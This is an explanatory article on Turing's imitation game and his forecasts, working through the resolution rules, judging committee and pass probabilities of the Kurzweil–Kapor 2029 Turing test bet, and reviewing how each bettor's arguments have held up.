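# Will a computer pass the Turing test by 2029? The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the record of AI milestone forecasts

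## What is the Turing test, and what did Turing himself predict?

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot do so reliably. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 under the name "imitation game", and it has since become the best-known test of whether machines can think. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict form of it before the end of 2029.

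The outcome of that bet depends on which Turing test is meant. Turing left much of the test unspecified, and later organisers filled the gaps in ways that make it far easier or far harder.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll. He called that absurd and proposed a game instead.

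Turing first describes the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a questioner (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead C. In Turing's example, C asks about hair, and the man describes a shingled cut with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman won't help much because the man can type the same thing.

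Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether C will guess wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this one. Later writers usually call C the interrogator or the judge. They call the human who plays against the machine the foil, a term from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

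The players communicate by teleprinter, so the judge cannot see, hear or touch them. Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw no more sense in penalising a machine for its looks than in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The judge can ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the player declines), a chess problem and a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764. The player takes half a minute over the sum and answers 105,621, when the correct answer is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

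### What Turing left open

Turing's 1950 paper leaves unclear who plays whom. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counted four pairings in it: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some readers have concluded that the computer must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, because Turing later made the human contestant a man and in 1952 spoke of a machine pretending to be a man.

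In Copeland's reading, the game between a man and a woman sets the benchmark for the machine. If men fool the judge in 40% of their games, a machine does well by fooling the judge in about 40% of its own. Neither 30% nor 50% is then a special threshold, and organisers have to run the man-woman game alongside the machine's test to find the pass mark. This reading fits Turing's wording well, but hardly anyone has run the test this way.

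Turing also did not specify how many judges or games the test needed, or how long each game should last, though he mentioned five minutes in his forecast. He wanted "average" judges, and in 1952 he added that they should not be experts on machines. He did not make clear whether the judge should know that one of the players is a machine.

Experimenters have had to choose between two formats. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a human at the same time and says which is the human, so guessing gives 50%. The machine has to seem more human than a real person. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says "human" or "machine". Turing sketched a two-party version in a BBC radio discussion, printed as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). In that version, a jury judges many times, sometimes facing a real man, and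 the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the three-party form as probably harder than the two-party form. One reason is that a judge with a single partner has nothing to compare an odd answer with and can put it down to a tired or peculiar human. A suspicious judge in a two-party test may also call everybody a machine, so the share of judges who take the machine for a human means little without the share who take the humans for humans.

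In an adversarial test, the organisers tell the judges to set traps and ask whatever is most likely to unmask a machine. Turing would have allowed such questions. Asked in 1952 what a judge might ask, he answered "Anything", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He also allowed the machine every sort of trick. Using expert judges makes the test stricter but departs from what he asked for.

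In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) reviewed how earlier organisers handled this, including those of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019; a 2014 event whose organisers announced a pass for "Eugene Goostman", a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy; and "Human or Not?", an online game with about 1.5 million players. The table lists these alongside Turing's own versions and two recent experiments.

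| Test | Form | Length | Standard for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 game | Three-party | Not stated | Judges err as often as in the man–woman game |
| Turing's 1952 version | Two-party, with a jury | Not stated | A "considerable proportion" of the jury taken in |
| Loebner Prize, silver medal | Three-party | 5 to 25 minutes over the years | Half of the judges fooled |
| "Eugene Goostman" event, 2014 | Three-party | 5 minutes | 30% of identifications wrong |
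| "Human or Not?" | Two-party | 2 minutes | Comparison with 50% |
| *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* | Three-party | 5 minutes; 15 in a later replication | Comparison with 50% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three-party | No limit | Comparison with the man–woman game |

In a five-minute three-party test, the judge divides the time between two conversations, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each. Temtsin and colleagues argue that a fixed limit also rewards stalling, since a long answer uses up time the judge could have spent on other questions. They complain that none of the earlier tests followed Turing's instructions. That is fair, though they had to make their own choices on matters the instructions didn't cover, such as barring computer science and philosophy students from the game with the machine.

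Others doubt that Turing was writing instructions for a practical test. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment that Turing deliberately varied to loosen his readers' idea of what a machine is. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) also calls it anachronistic to treat the game as a practical test. In a talk from about 1951, Turing said it was cheating to shape a machine's experience towards a result fixed in advance. Gonçalves infers that a machine specially prepared for the test cannot validly take it, and that nobody has therefore ever seen a practical Turing test.

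This account explains well why the rules are so loose. But Turing also wrote in 1950 that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". He seems to have expected that somebody might run it. People who bet on the outcome have to treat the test as a real experiment anyway, and have to write the missing rules.

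### Fifty years, or at least a hundred

At the start of the paper's sixth section, Turing wrote that he believed it would be possible in about fifty years to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling correctly which player was which after five minutes of questions. He also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

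The storage figure of 10^9 binary digits is about 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer that Turing worked with held about 165,000 digits, roughly a six-thousandth of that. He based the figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower estimates and guessed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a small part of that capacity. He thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough.

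Turing did worry about programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion digits). He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it.

Turing's hardware prediction was remarkably accurate. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) notes that personal computers with 128 megabytes of main memory became common around 2000. Only experiments with real judges can settle whether his prediction about conversation was right.

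Turing's 70% was a forecast of how far machines would have come by about the year 2000, and he never made it the pass mark. A machine could fulfil the forecast even if judges identified it correctly in seven games out of ten, which is much better than chance. Others later turned the figure into a pass mark. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, defines passing as fooling the judge at least 30% of the time, and the organisers of the 2014 event announced their result on the same basis. Temtsin and colleagues call this a misreading of Turing. The misreading is understandable, because no other version of the game in Turing's paper comes with a number of minutes or a percentage.

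Turing gave a much later estimate, equivalent to 2052 at the earliest, in a BBC discussion in January 1952 with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Proudfoot, working from the surviving scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum that Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", in Newman's phrase.

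Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. That is right if passing means standing up to unlimited questioning. Turing's 1950 forecast was for an easier test, in which an average judge had five minutes and could still be right most of the time. He could consistently make that forecast and doubt that a machine would pass the harder test by then. He may also have grown more cautious. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper had already made him so. Either way, the bet's deadline of 2029 falls between Turing's two dates.

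### Too easy, or too hard

Critics of the test have long complained that judges are gullible. ELIZA, a 1966 program that did little more than turn users' own words back on them, convinced some people they were talking to a person. The winner of the first Loebner contest owed part of its success to imitating human typing errors. If such tricks are enough, a pass is evidence of the judges' gullibility. Longer sessions and harder questions help. Turing's comparison with the man and the woman would also help, because the man fools a gullible judge more often too, which raises the score the machine has to match.

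Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised a related objection in 1956, that a machine might in principle pass the test without thinking, by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Copeland answers that no such table could exist and be searched in reasonable time in the actual world, and that Turing claimed only that success in the actual world is good evidence of thought.

The opposite objection is that the test is too hard, because the machine has to imitate a human while its human competitor can answer naturally. Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might think in a way very unlike people. He called the objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes anyway. As Copeland puts it, passing may be sufficient for thinking without being necessary.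 The objection matters for forecasting because a machine could outdo people at most intellectual work and still fail the test by sounding like a machine.

### How to judge a forecast

A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it came true. Turing's 1950 forecast has better criteria than many because it gives a rough date, a length of questioning, a kind of judge and a percentage. But "about fifty years" might mean 1995 or 2005. More seriously, he wrote that such programming would be *possible*, so the lack of a successful machine in 2000 would not strictly have proved him wrong, since perhaps nobody had tried hard enough. A question fit to bet on specifies the deadline, the format, the judges, the threshold and the person who rules on disputes. These details can change the result, because a computer could pass a five-minute test with students years before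 it could pass a two-hour test with hostile experts.

People put probabilities on such questions in two main ways. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus collects and combines its users' probabilities. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 85 cents implies a probability of about 85%. At that price, a trader who believes the probability is 90% expects to gain five cents on each share and buys, a trader who believes it is 80% sells, and the price settles somewhere between them. The price is only a rough guide to the probability, because fees, thin trading and the wait for payment distort it. At 4% interest, a dollar due in three years is worth about 89 cents today, so even shares in an event that is certain to happen may trade well below a dollar.

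A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gave an 85% chance happened about 85% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. But calibration alone is a weak standard. If 30% of the questions in a set end in yes, someone who answers "30%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told us which are more likely to end in yes.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, also takes account of how well a forecaster separates the questions that end in yes from those that end in no. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 85% scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if the event happens and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 if it does not. Saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up both outcomes and gives twice these figures,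 so scores from different sources are not always comparable.)

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 85% and says so has an expected score of 0.85 × 0.0225 + 0.15 × 0.7225, which is 0.1275. If she exaggerates to 95% or hedges down to 75%, her expected score worsens to 0.1375. The scoring doesn't work well on a single question. A forecaster who gives 85% to a yes in 2029 and sees a no will score 0.7225, but even a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on about three in twenty of her 85% forecasts.

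## What exactly would settle the 2029 bet?

Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated the resolution criteria of their bet for months. Kurzweil recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) that even the words "machine" and "human" gave them trouble. He wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them on 9 April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. The rules specify most of what Turing left open, including the length of the interviews and the pass mark, but they leave a gap in the scoring that could decide who wins.

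### The stakes and the deadline

The wager is the first on Long Bets, a site for public bets. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to long-term thinking, launched the site in the same month. Formally, Kapor made the prediction and Kurzweil challenged it. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed on the wording "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The stakes total $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

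The detailed rules give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, although "by 2029" could mean before that year begins. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test in time, and "otherwise" Kapor does. Read literally, that means Kapor also wins if nobody ever holds a test.

Long Bets allows no partial wins and requires even odds, so each man's share is about $10,000. Under the site's general rules, bettors pay at the start and the money goes into an investment fund. Long Now keeps half of the growth, and the winner's charity gets the stakes and the other half. A winner who is still alive at the end can pick a different charity.

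The stakes are a poor guide to how confident either man was, because at even odds each only had to think himself slightly more likely to win than lose. The bet also made little financial sense for either of them. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, assumed that the fund would grow by 3% a year and the stock market by 7%. On those figures, if a bet runs for longer than about 18 years, even a bettor who is certain to win would raise more for charity by buying shares, and this one runs for 27.

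### Who runs the test

A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and these two members choose the third. If they can't agree, Long Now appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable and has named nobody, Long Now fills his seat and must look for the person who best represents the views in his original 2002 essay.

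The committee picks the judges and the foils and writes the detailed instructions for everybody, including the computer. Its main duty is to prevent cheating. Where the general rules give no answer, it must follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can, which may not help much. For example, Turing wanted average judges, while Kapor's essay has "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine and Kurzweil's assumes a competent one. The rules require only that the committee use its best judgment. They don't require experts or an adversarial test, though the committee could tell the judges to set traps.

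Any committee member, including Kurzweil, can call for a session "from time to time" before 2029, and so can Long Now. Whoever calls a session selects the one computer it tests. A committee member who calls an early session has to pay for it or raise the money. Long Now can refuse to conduct more than two early sessions if it finds them too great an administrative burden. The caller doesn't have to fund the final session, in 2029, but the rules don't specify who does.

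Kurzweil and Kapor also made the rules hard to change. They can amend the rules only if the rules contradict themselves, conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or can't feasibly be carried out. Both men must agree to the change, but if either is unavailable, the committee can make it on the same grounds.

The ground about Turing's aim could matter if judges identify a computer only because it knows too much or answers too well. Kurzweil might argue that such a failure doesn't show whether the machine has human-level intelligence. But as long as Kapor is available, Kurzweil needs his consent, and Kapor has little reason to give it. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, pointed out that Kapor's essay is specifically about how hard it is to imitate a human precisely. A machine that judges identify because it is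 too clever has failed to do that.

### Three judges, four candidates

In each trial, three judges interview the same four candidates: the computer and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Otherwise a judge could recognise a friend's turns of phrase, or ask a well-known person about her published work.

Each judge chats with each candidate, human or machine, for two hours. That comes to eight hours per judge, six per candidate and 24 for the whole trial. A session has at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews.

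A judge talks to one candidate at a time but gives no verdict until she has interviewed all four, so she can compare an odd answer with what the others wrote. This differs from both the standard two-party test and the standard three-party one. The messages are text only, as in the instant messaging of 2001. Kurzweil and Kapor left the choice of equipment to the committee, which will have to decide, for instance, whether judges see a reply as the candidate types it or only when it is finished. If judges see the typing, the computer has to imitate human typing as well as human conversation.

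The foils and the computer should all respond in as human a way as they can, and all of them may lie. The computer has to lie, since it cannot truthfully describe a childhood. Because the foils may also invent life stories, catching a candidate in a false one doesn't prove that the candidate is the computer. In practice, though, the foils have little reason to lie, while the computer has to keep an invented life consistent through six hours of questions from three people.

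The bet's terms, which took a long time to negotiate, define a human as a biological person in the 2001 sense of the term. That person can't be genetically enhanced beyond the human level of that year or get help from machine intelligence, whether from an implant or an external computer. A computer can use any technology except biological neurons, though it may emulate them.

The mention of external computers has become more important since 2002. It would stop a judge from pasting replies into a chatbot and asking which candidate sounds artificial, and a foil from asking one for help with a hard question. Read very strictly, it might even exclude people who rely on AI tools in their daily work. Kurzweil and Kapor can hardly have meant that, because by 2029 it could rule out a large part of the population. The committee could reasonably read the wording as a ban on using such tools during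 the session.

### Fooling two judges out of three

The computer has to satisfy two conditions. At the end of the interviews, each judge labels each of the four candidates "human" or "machine". The first condition is that at least two of the three judges must label the computer "human".

The rules contain no probabilities, so all the pass probabilities from here on are original calculations from their wording. Suppose that the computer fools each judge independently with probability p. It fools all three with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance of satisfying the first condition:

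3p² − 2p³

| Chance of fooling one judge | Chance of fooling at least two of three |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

Deciding by a majority of three judges raises the chance of passing for a computer that fools most judges and lowers it for one that fools fewer than half, but the effect is modest with so few judges. A computer that fools only 30% of judges would still pass about once in five attempts.

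The judges will probably not be independent, because all three talk to the same computer and compare it with the same foils. If one foil writes very stiffly, all three may suspect him of being the computer. If the judges always agreed, the chance of satisfying the condition would be p, so a computer that fools 67% of judges would succeed 67% of the time, instead of the 75% expected if they were independent.

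The result also depends on how many candidates the judges label as machines. If they know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine and guess at random, each picks the computer a quarter of the time. The computer then has a 75% chance of fooling each judge and an 84% chance of satisfying the condition. But Kurzweil and Kapor did not require judges to name exactly one machine, so a judge can label two candidates as machines, or all four, or none.

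### The ranking

For the second condition, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle of its three ranks, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

This guards against lenient judges. Someone who calls all four candidates human has told the committee nothing about the computer, but she still has to put somebody last. The ranking can also defeat a computer that has fooled everybody, as in this invented example:

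| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Foil C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Every judge ranked a foil last. If each judge calls only that foil a machine, the computer has fooled all three and easily satisfies the first condition. It fails the second because its median rank of 2 beats only Foil A's.

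If the judges cannot tell the computer from the foils, they may as well rank the four candidates at random. Each judge then has a 50% chance of ranking the computer in the upper half, at 3 or 4. By the formula above, at least two of the three judges will do so half of the time, giving the computer a median of 3 or 4. That is always enough, because a median of 4 requires a rank of 4 from at least two judges. Only one candidate can have that, so a computer with a median of 3 ties or beats at least two foils.

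A computer with a median of 1 always fails, but one with a median of 2 can pass if at least two foils also have medians of 2 or less. This happens only if the judges disagree in an unusual way. For example, they might all rank the same foil as most human and rotate the computer and the other two foils through the remaining places, so that each of those three gets a 1, a 2 and a 3.

Three judges can rank four candidates in 24³ = 13,824 ways. The computer has a median rank of 3 or 4 in 6,912 of these, and passes in all of them. In another 864 it has a median of 2 and passes because tied medians count in its favour. If every ranking were equally likely, its chance of passing would therefore be 7,776/13,824, or 9/16, about 56%. If medians could not tie, the chance would be exactly one half, since the computer would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places and the top two would pass.

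So even a perfect mimic would fail the ranking in 44% of trials. If each judge calls only her lowest-ranked candidate a machine, adding the first condition does not lower the mimic's chances further, because a computer that two judges call a machine has a median rank of 1 and also fails the ranking. If each judge instead calls her bottom two candidates machines, the first condition becomes the stricter one, and the mimic's chance of passing both falls from 56% to 50%.

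This is an odd way to treat a machine that is indistinguishable from a person. A human foil tested in the computer's place would fail just as often. To pass dependably, a computer has to seem more human than most of the foils. If each judge independently had an 80% chance of putting it in the upper half of her list, it would pass the ranking about 90% of the time. But if that chance were only 40%, which would make the computer noticeably worse than a person, it would still pass at least 35% of the time. A single trial with three judges is too small to distinguish these cases well.

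### How many trials must the computer pass?

More trials would reduce the role of luck, and the rules require at least three in each session. But Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how to combine the results. They defined both conditions by the votes of three judges and wrote that a computer that meets both has passed the Turing test, without mentioning trials again.

If the rules are read literally, one successful trial would be enough, since the computer would then have met both conditions. In that case, it is hard to see why anybody would insist on at least three trials, except to give the computer several chances. If the aim was to guard against a lucky result, the committee should require two or even three passes.

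The choice greatly affects a perfect mimic's chances. The next table shows those chances, considering only the ranking condition and treating the trials as independent. The last column assumes two sessions before 2029 and the final one, with three trials in each.

| Trials the computer must pass | Chance in one session | Chance in at least one of three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 92% | 99.9% |
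| Two of three | 59% | 93% |
| All three | 18% | 44% |

The rules don't say how many of the three trials a computer must pass, and in a single session that choice can make the same machine a heavy favourite or a heavy underdog. Requiring all three passes seems too harsh, because a machine that no judge could tell from a human would fail more than four sessions in five. Requiring only one is too lenient. The weaker computer described above, which judges put in the upper half of their lists only 40% of the time, would have at least a 73% chance of satisfying the ranking condition in one or more trials. Its chance of doing so in at least two would be about 28%, or slightly more with ties. Requiring two passes looks like the most sensible compromise, but the committee could choose another rule, such as pooling all nine judges' votes. A commenter on Manifold's page suspected that the committee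 might want more evidence than the votes of two judges out of three.

Repeated sessions favour Kurzweil. He wins if a computer passes at any time before the deadline, and a failed session costs him money but doesn't lose him the bet. Long Now cannot turn down three sessions as too burdensome. Kapor could reasonably complain that a machine with three chances faces an easier test than a machine with one, but he agreed to this.

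The assumption of independence may also fail. The rules don't make clear whether the committee has to appoint new judges and foils for each trial. If the same three judges question the same computer and foils in all three trials, they will have spent 18 hours with the computer between them. By the third trial they may have learned the habits of all four candidates and may recognise them from the first. In that case the three trials would mostly repeat a single result. New judges and foils for each trial would make the session a much better test.

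The committee could fill these gaps when it writes the detailed rules for the session. It would be wise to do so before the result is known, because afterwards each bettor would know which reading makes him the winner. Even beforehand, Kurzweil's representative has a reason to prefer one pass and Kapor's to prefer three. The third member may have the deciding vote, although the bet's rules don't provide for majority decisions and leave the committee to work out its own procedure for deadlocks.

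### Settling the bet without a test

Kurzweil and Kapor could also end the bet by agreement, since the general rules of Long Bets treat a bet as settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. This can happen early. In May 2017, Ted Seides conceded his bet on the site with the investor Warren Buffett several months before it ended. Buffett had bet that an index fund of large American companies would outperform a selection of hedge funds.

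In 2014 both men declined to treat an outside test as decisive. The University of Reading announced that the chatbot "Eugene Goostman" had passed a Turing test at an event it ran, and Long Now asked on Twitter whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet. Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil said the congratulations he was receiving from around the world were premature. He objected to the five-minute limit and to the chatbot's persona of a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language, which he thought effectively restricted the test.

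The five-minute limit clearly conflicts with the bet's rules, but the persona is allowed, because every candidate may invent a life story and no rule bars a computer from claiming to be a foreign teenager. The committee could forbid such a persona in its instructions. Two hours of questions would also make it much harder for a computer to pass by using one.

Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when Long Now announces a winner. The question's writer adds that Long Now will arrange a test and that no other test will play any role. This reading is natural because the rules define a pass by their own procedure, with judges the committee has chosen. A university experiment therefore cannot win the bet for Kurzweil by itself, even if its organisers copy the two-hour interviews exactly. It could still persuade Kapor to concede, which would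 make an official session unnecessary. Another commenter on *AGI When?* thought such questions would most likely resolve through a concession without any test.

If the two men disagree, or if either of them has died, Long Now decides who won. When Gwern reviewed its record in 2017, about nine bets had finished, and he knew of no complaints about the judging.

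## Why did Kurzweil say yes and Kapor no, and how have their reasons held up?

When Kurzweil published the rules in April 2002, he and Kapor each added an essay explaining why he expected to win. Kurzweil argued mostly from the growth of computing power, and Kapor from what it takes to be a person. They disagreed most directly over whether a machine could learn enough about human life by reading, the question on which the most evidence has since emerged.

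### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Kurzweil began with hardware. The amount of computing that a dollar buys had grown exponentially for decades, and had kept growing as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, and then to integrated circuits. He saw no reason for this growth to stop when the current kind of chip reached its limits.

He then estimated the speed of the brain. He gave it 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, and assumed that each connection performs 200 operations a second:

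10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 operations a second

Kurzweil expected computers to reach his estimate of the brain's speed before 2020. The estimate is crude, because nobody has shown that one signal across a connection is equivalent to one calculation. But exponential growth limits how much an error would change the date. If computing power doubles every year, as Kurzweil claimed at the time, a brain ten times faster than he thought delays the date by a little over three years, and one a thousand times faster delays it by about ten.

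A fast computer still needs the right program, and Kurzweil expected to find it in the brain. He thought scans would become detailed enough for researchers to work out the methods each brain region uses, and engineers would build those methods into machines. A machine that could learn as people do would then read all of human literature. His dates left roughly ten years for all this after the hardware arrived.

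Kurzweil defended his timetable by arguing that progress was speeding up. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (2002), he claimed that the pace of fundamental technical change doubled every decade, so the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 pace. He seems to have added 20, 40 and 80, which applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is about 100 years. The larger problem is that technical progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can check either number.

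### Kapor's objections

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor thought no one could foresee when, or even whether, a machine would pass. A judge can ask about art, science, friendships or the candidate's own past, and can jump between them with unusual analogies. Kapor could imagine a computer scoring perfectly on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. IBM's Watson did win a *Jeopardy!* match in 2011. Kapor found it much harder to imagine a computer with the full range of human creativity, and he suspected that people who expected one had too low an opinion of humans.

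Kapor argued that a computer cannot have human experiences because it has no sense organs, feelings or awareness. People have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, and are conscious, and their feelings shape what they are able to think. He concluded that a smart and hostile judge would catch a computer by asking about such experiences.

That conclusion needs another step, because a machine might know a lot about experiences it has never had. Kapor supplied it with the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, with book learning layered on top, and that nobody has ever written down most of what people know about physical sensation, perception and emotion. In his view, a machine that had scanned a whole library would be a kind of savant, with huge knowledge and startling gaps, and a judge could spot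 it as easily as she could spot a human savant.

Kapor also distrusted the forecasters. In the 1950s, programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems began to approach human performance, and researchers expected much more to follow, but it didn't. In the 1980s, investors rushed into expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists by applying stored knowledge. The systems worked only on narrow, rigid subjects, and companies that had promised more failed. He directed this criticism at people with extreme views and exempted most AI researchers.

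Kapor also thought Kurzweil was stretching a metaphor. Earlier scientists had compared the heart to a pump and the brain to a telephone switchboard, and Kapor predicted that the comparison with a computer would also be abandoned. The heart is a pump, however, so that example somewhat supports Kurzweil. Kapor's more serious point was that nobody knew whether information processing in networks of neurons accounts for everything a conscious person does. Hormones, for example, regulate emotion, which affects thinking.

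### What Kurzweil conceded

Kurzweil accepted much of this. He agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, called the ability to perceive and respond to it the most complex thing people do, and made it the main target of his planned research on the brain. He also agreed about expert systems, but said that much criticism of AI applied only to that approach. He argued that human intelligence relies mainly on recognising patterns, and that machines that did the same would need quite different methods. He considered the system that controls hormones far simpler and slower than the brain, so he expected it to add little to the work.

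Kurzweil's best answer to Kapor was about consciousness. The Turing test measures performance, so a machine needs the outward abilities that go with consciousness, such as reflecting on itself and modelling its relations with others. Whether it feels anything does not affect the verdict. Kapor could reply that only a being with real feelings would perform convincingly, but judges can test whether a machine performs convincingly by questioning it, without first settling whether it has feelings.

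Kurzweil was less convincing on tacit knowledge, which he called the most compelling of Kapor's arguments. He agreed that most experience is not book learning. He replied that future machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing them over the web. This made his prediction harder to fulfill, because it now required machines that could learn from experience as well as from books.

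Kurzweil added that even people find an invented past harder to defend than a true one. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human, and wrote that he was betting one would.

### The hardware arrived, but not by way of the brain

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2002 he estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, and China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer exceeded that in 2013. In a March 2025 interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*), Kurzweil said that Nvidia's latest chip performed half a trillion calculations a second per dollar of its price. At that rate, the computing power he estimated for a brain costs about $40,000.

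Computing per dollar has grown more slowly on average than Kurzweil claimed in 2002. He told TWiT that a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computing as it did in 1939, which is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months. Growth may have been faster in recent years, but at 18 months per doubling, underestimating the brain's computing power a thousandfold would delay his forecast by 15 years rather than ten.

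Kurzweil's account of where 2029 comes from has also changed. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had calculated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations a second and that this would happen in 2029. That is 20,000 times lower than his figure for the bet, a gap that would take 14 years to close even if computing power doubled every year. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, the unit on his chart. The two figures would then be compatible, and the computing power he thought in 2002 would match a brain would cost $20,000 in 2029. Even so, in 2002 he expected the hardware before 2020 and allowed the remaining years for research on the brain, whereas in 2024 he spoke as if the hardware alone set the date.

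Brain scans and other research on the brain turned out to be unnecessary for building machines that hold a fluent conversation. Companies built them by training large language models on text that people had put online, as Fortune (2023) described. A model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. People then judge its answers, and the developers use those judgments to train it further.

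Kurzweil still deserves some credit for predicting the method. He expected massively parallel machines that organised themselves and recognised patterns, and language models fit that description much better than expert systems. Language models also use artificial neural networks, which were loosely inspired by the brain. But he expected a complex "system of systems", each built with a different method, whereas the core of a language model repeats one general design many times.

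Kurzweil also had the order wrong. He wanted engineers to copy the brain's way of learning first and then let the machine read. In practice, machines got most of their ability with language from reading. Kapor had predicted that learning from books would fail, and Kurzweil had defended his plan by promising that machines would have bodies.

The bet doesn't require any particular method, so none of this affects it, but it does affect how much one should trust Kurzweil's next forecast. He told TWiT that without the growth in computing there would be no large language models, and he is probably right. Cheap computing lets researchers try many methods, so a forecaster can get the date roughly right without knowing which one will work. But his chart couldn't show that *any* method would work by 2029, so if a computer passes in time, he will have been right partly by luck.

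### Can a judge use human experience to expose a machine?

Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge is hard to apply to a test conducted in text, because the human foils have to type their answers too. If a foil knows how a cello feels against her chest but cannot put it into words, the judge learns nothing from that knowledge. If she can put it into words, other cellists have probably done so as well, and the machine may have been trained on their descriptions.

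Kapor was also thinking of scanned books and other printed matter. Millions of people online complain about their knees, describe bad first dates and argue about how to fold a fitted sheet. Their writing is much closer to a judge's questions and a foil's answers than most library books are. Much of the knowledge he considered unwritten may have been missing only from print.

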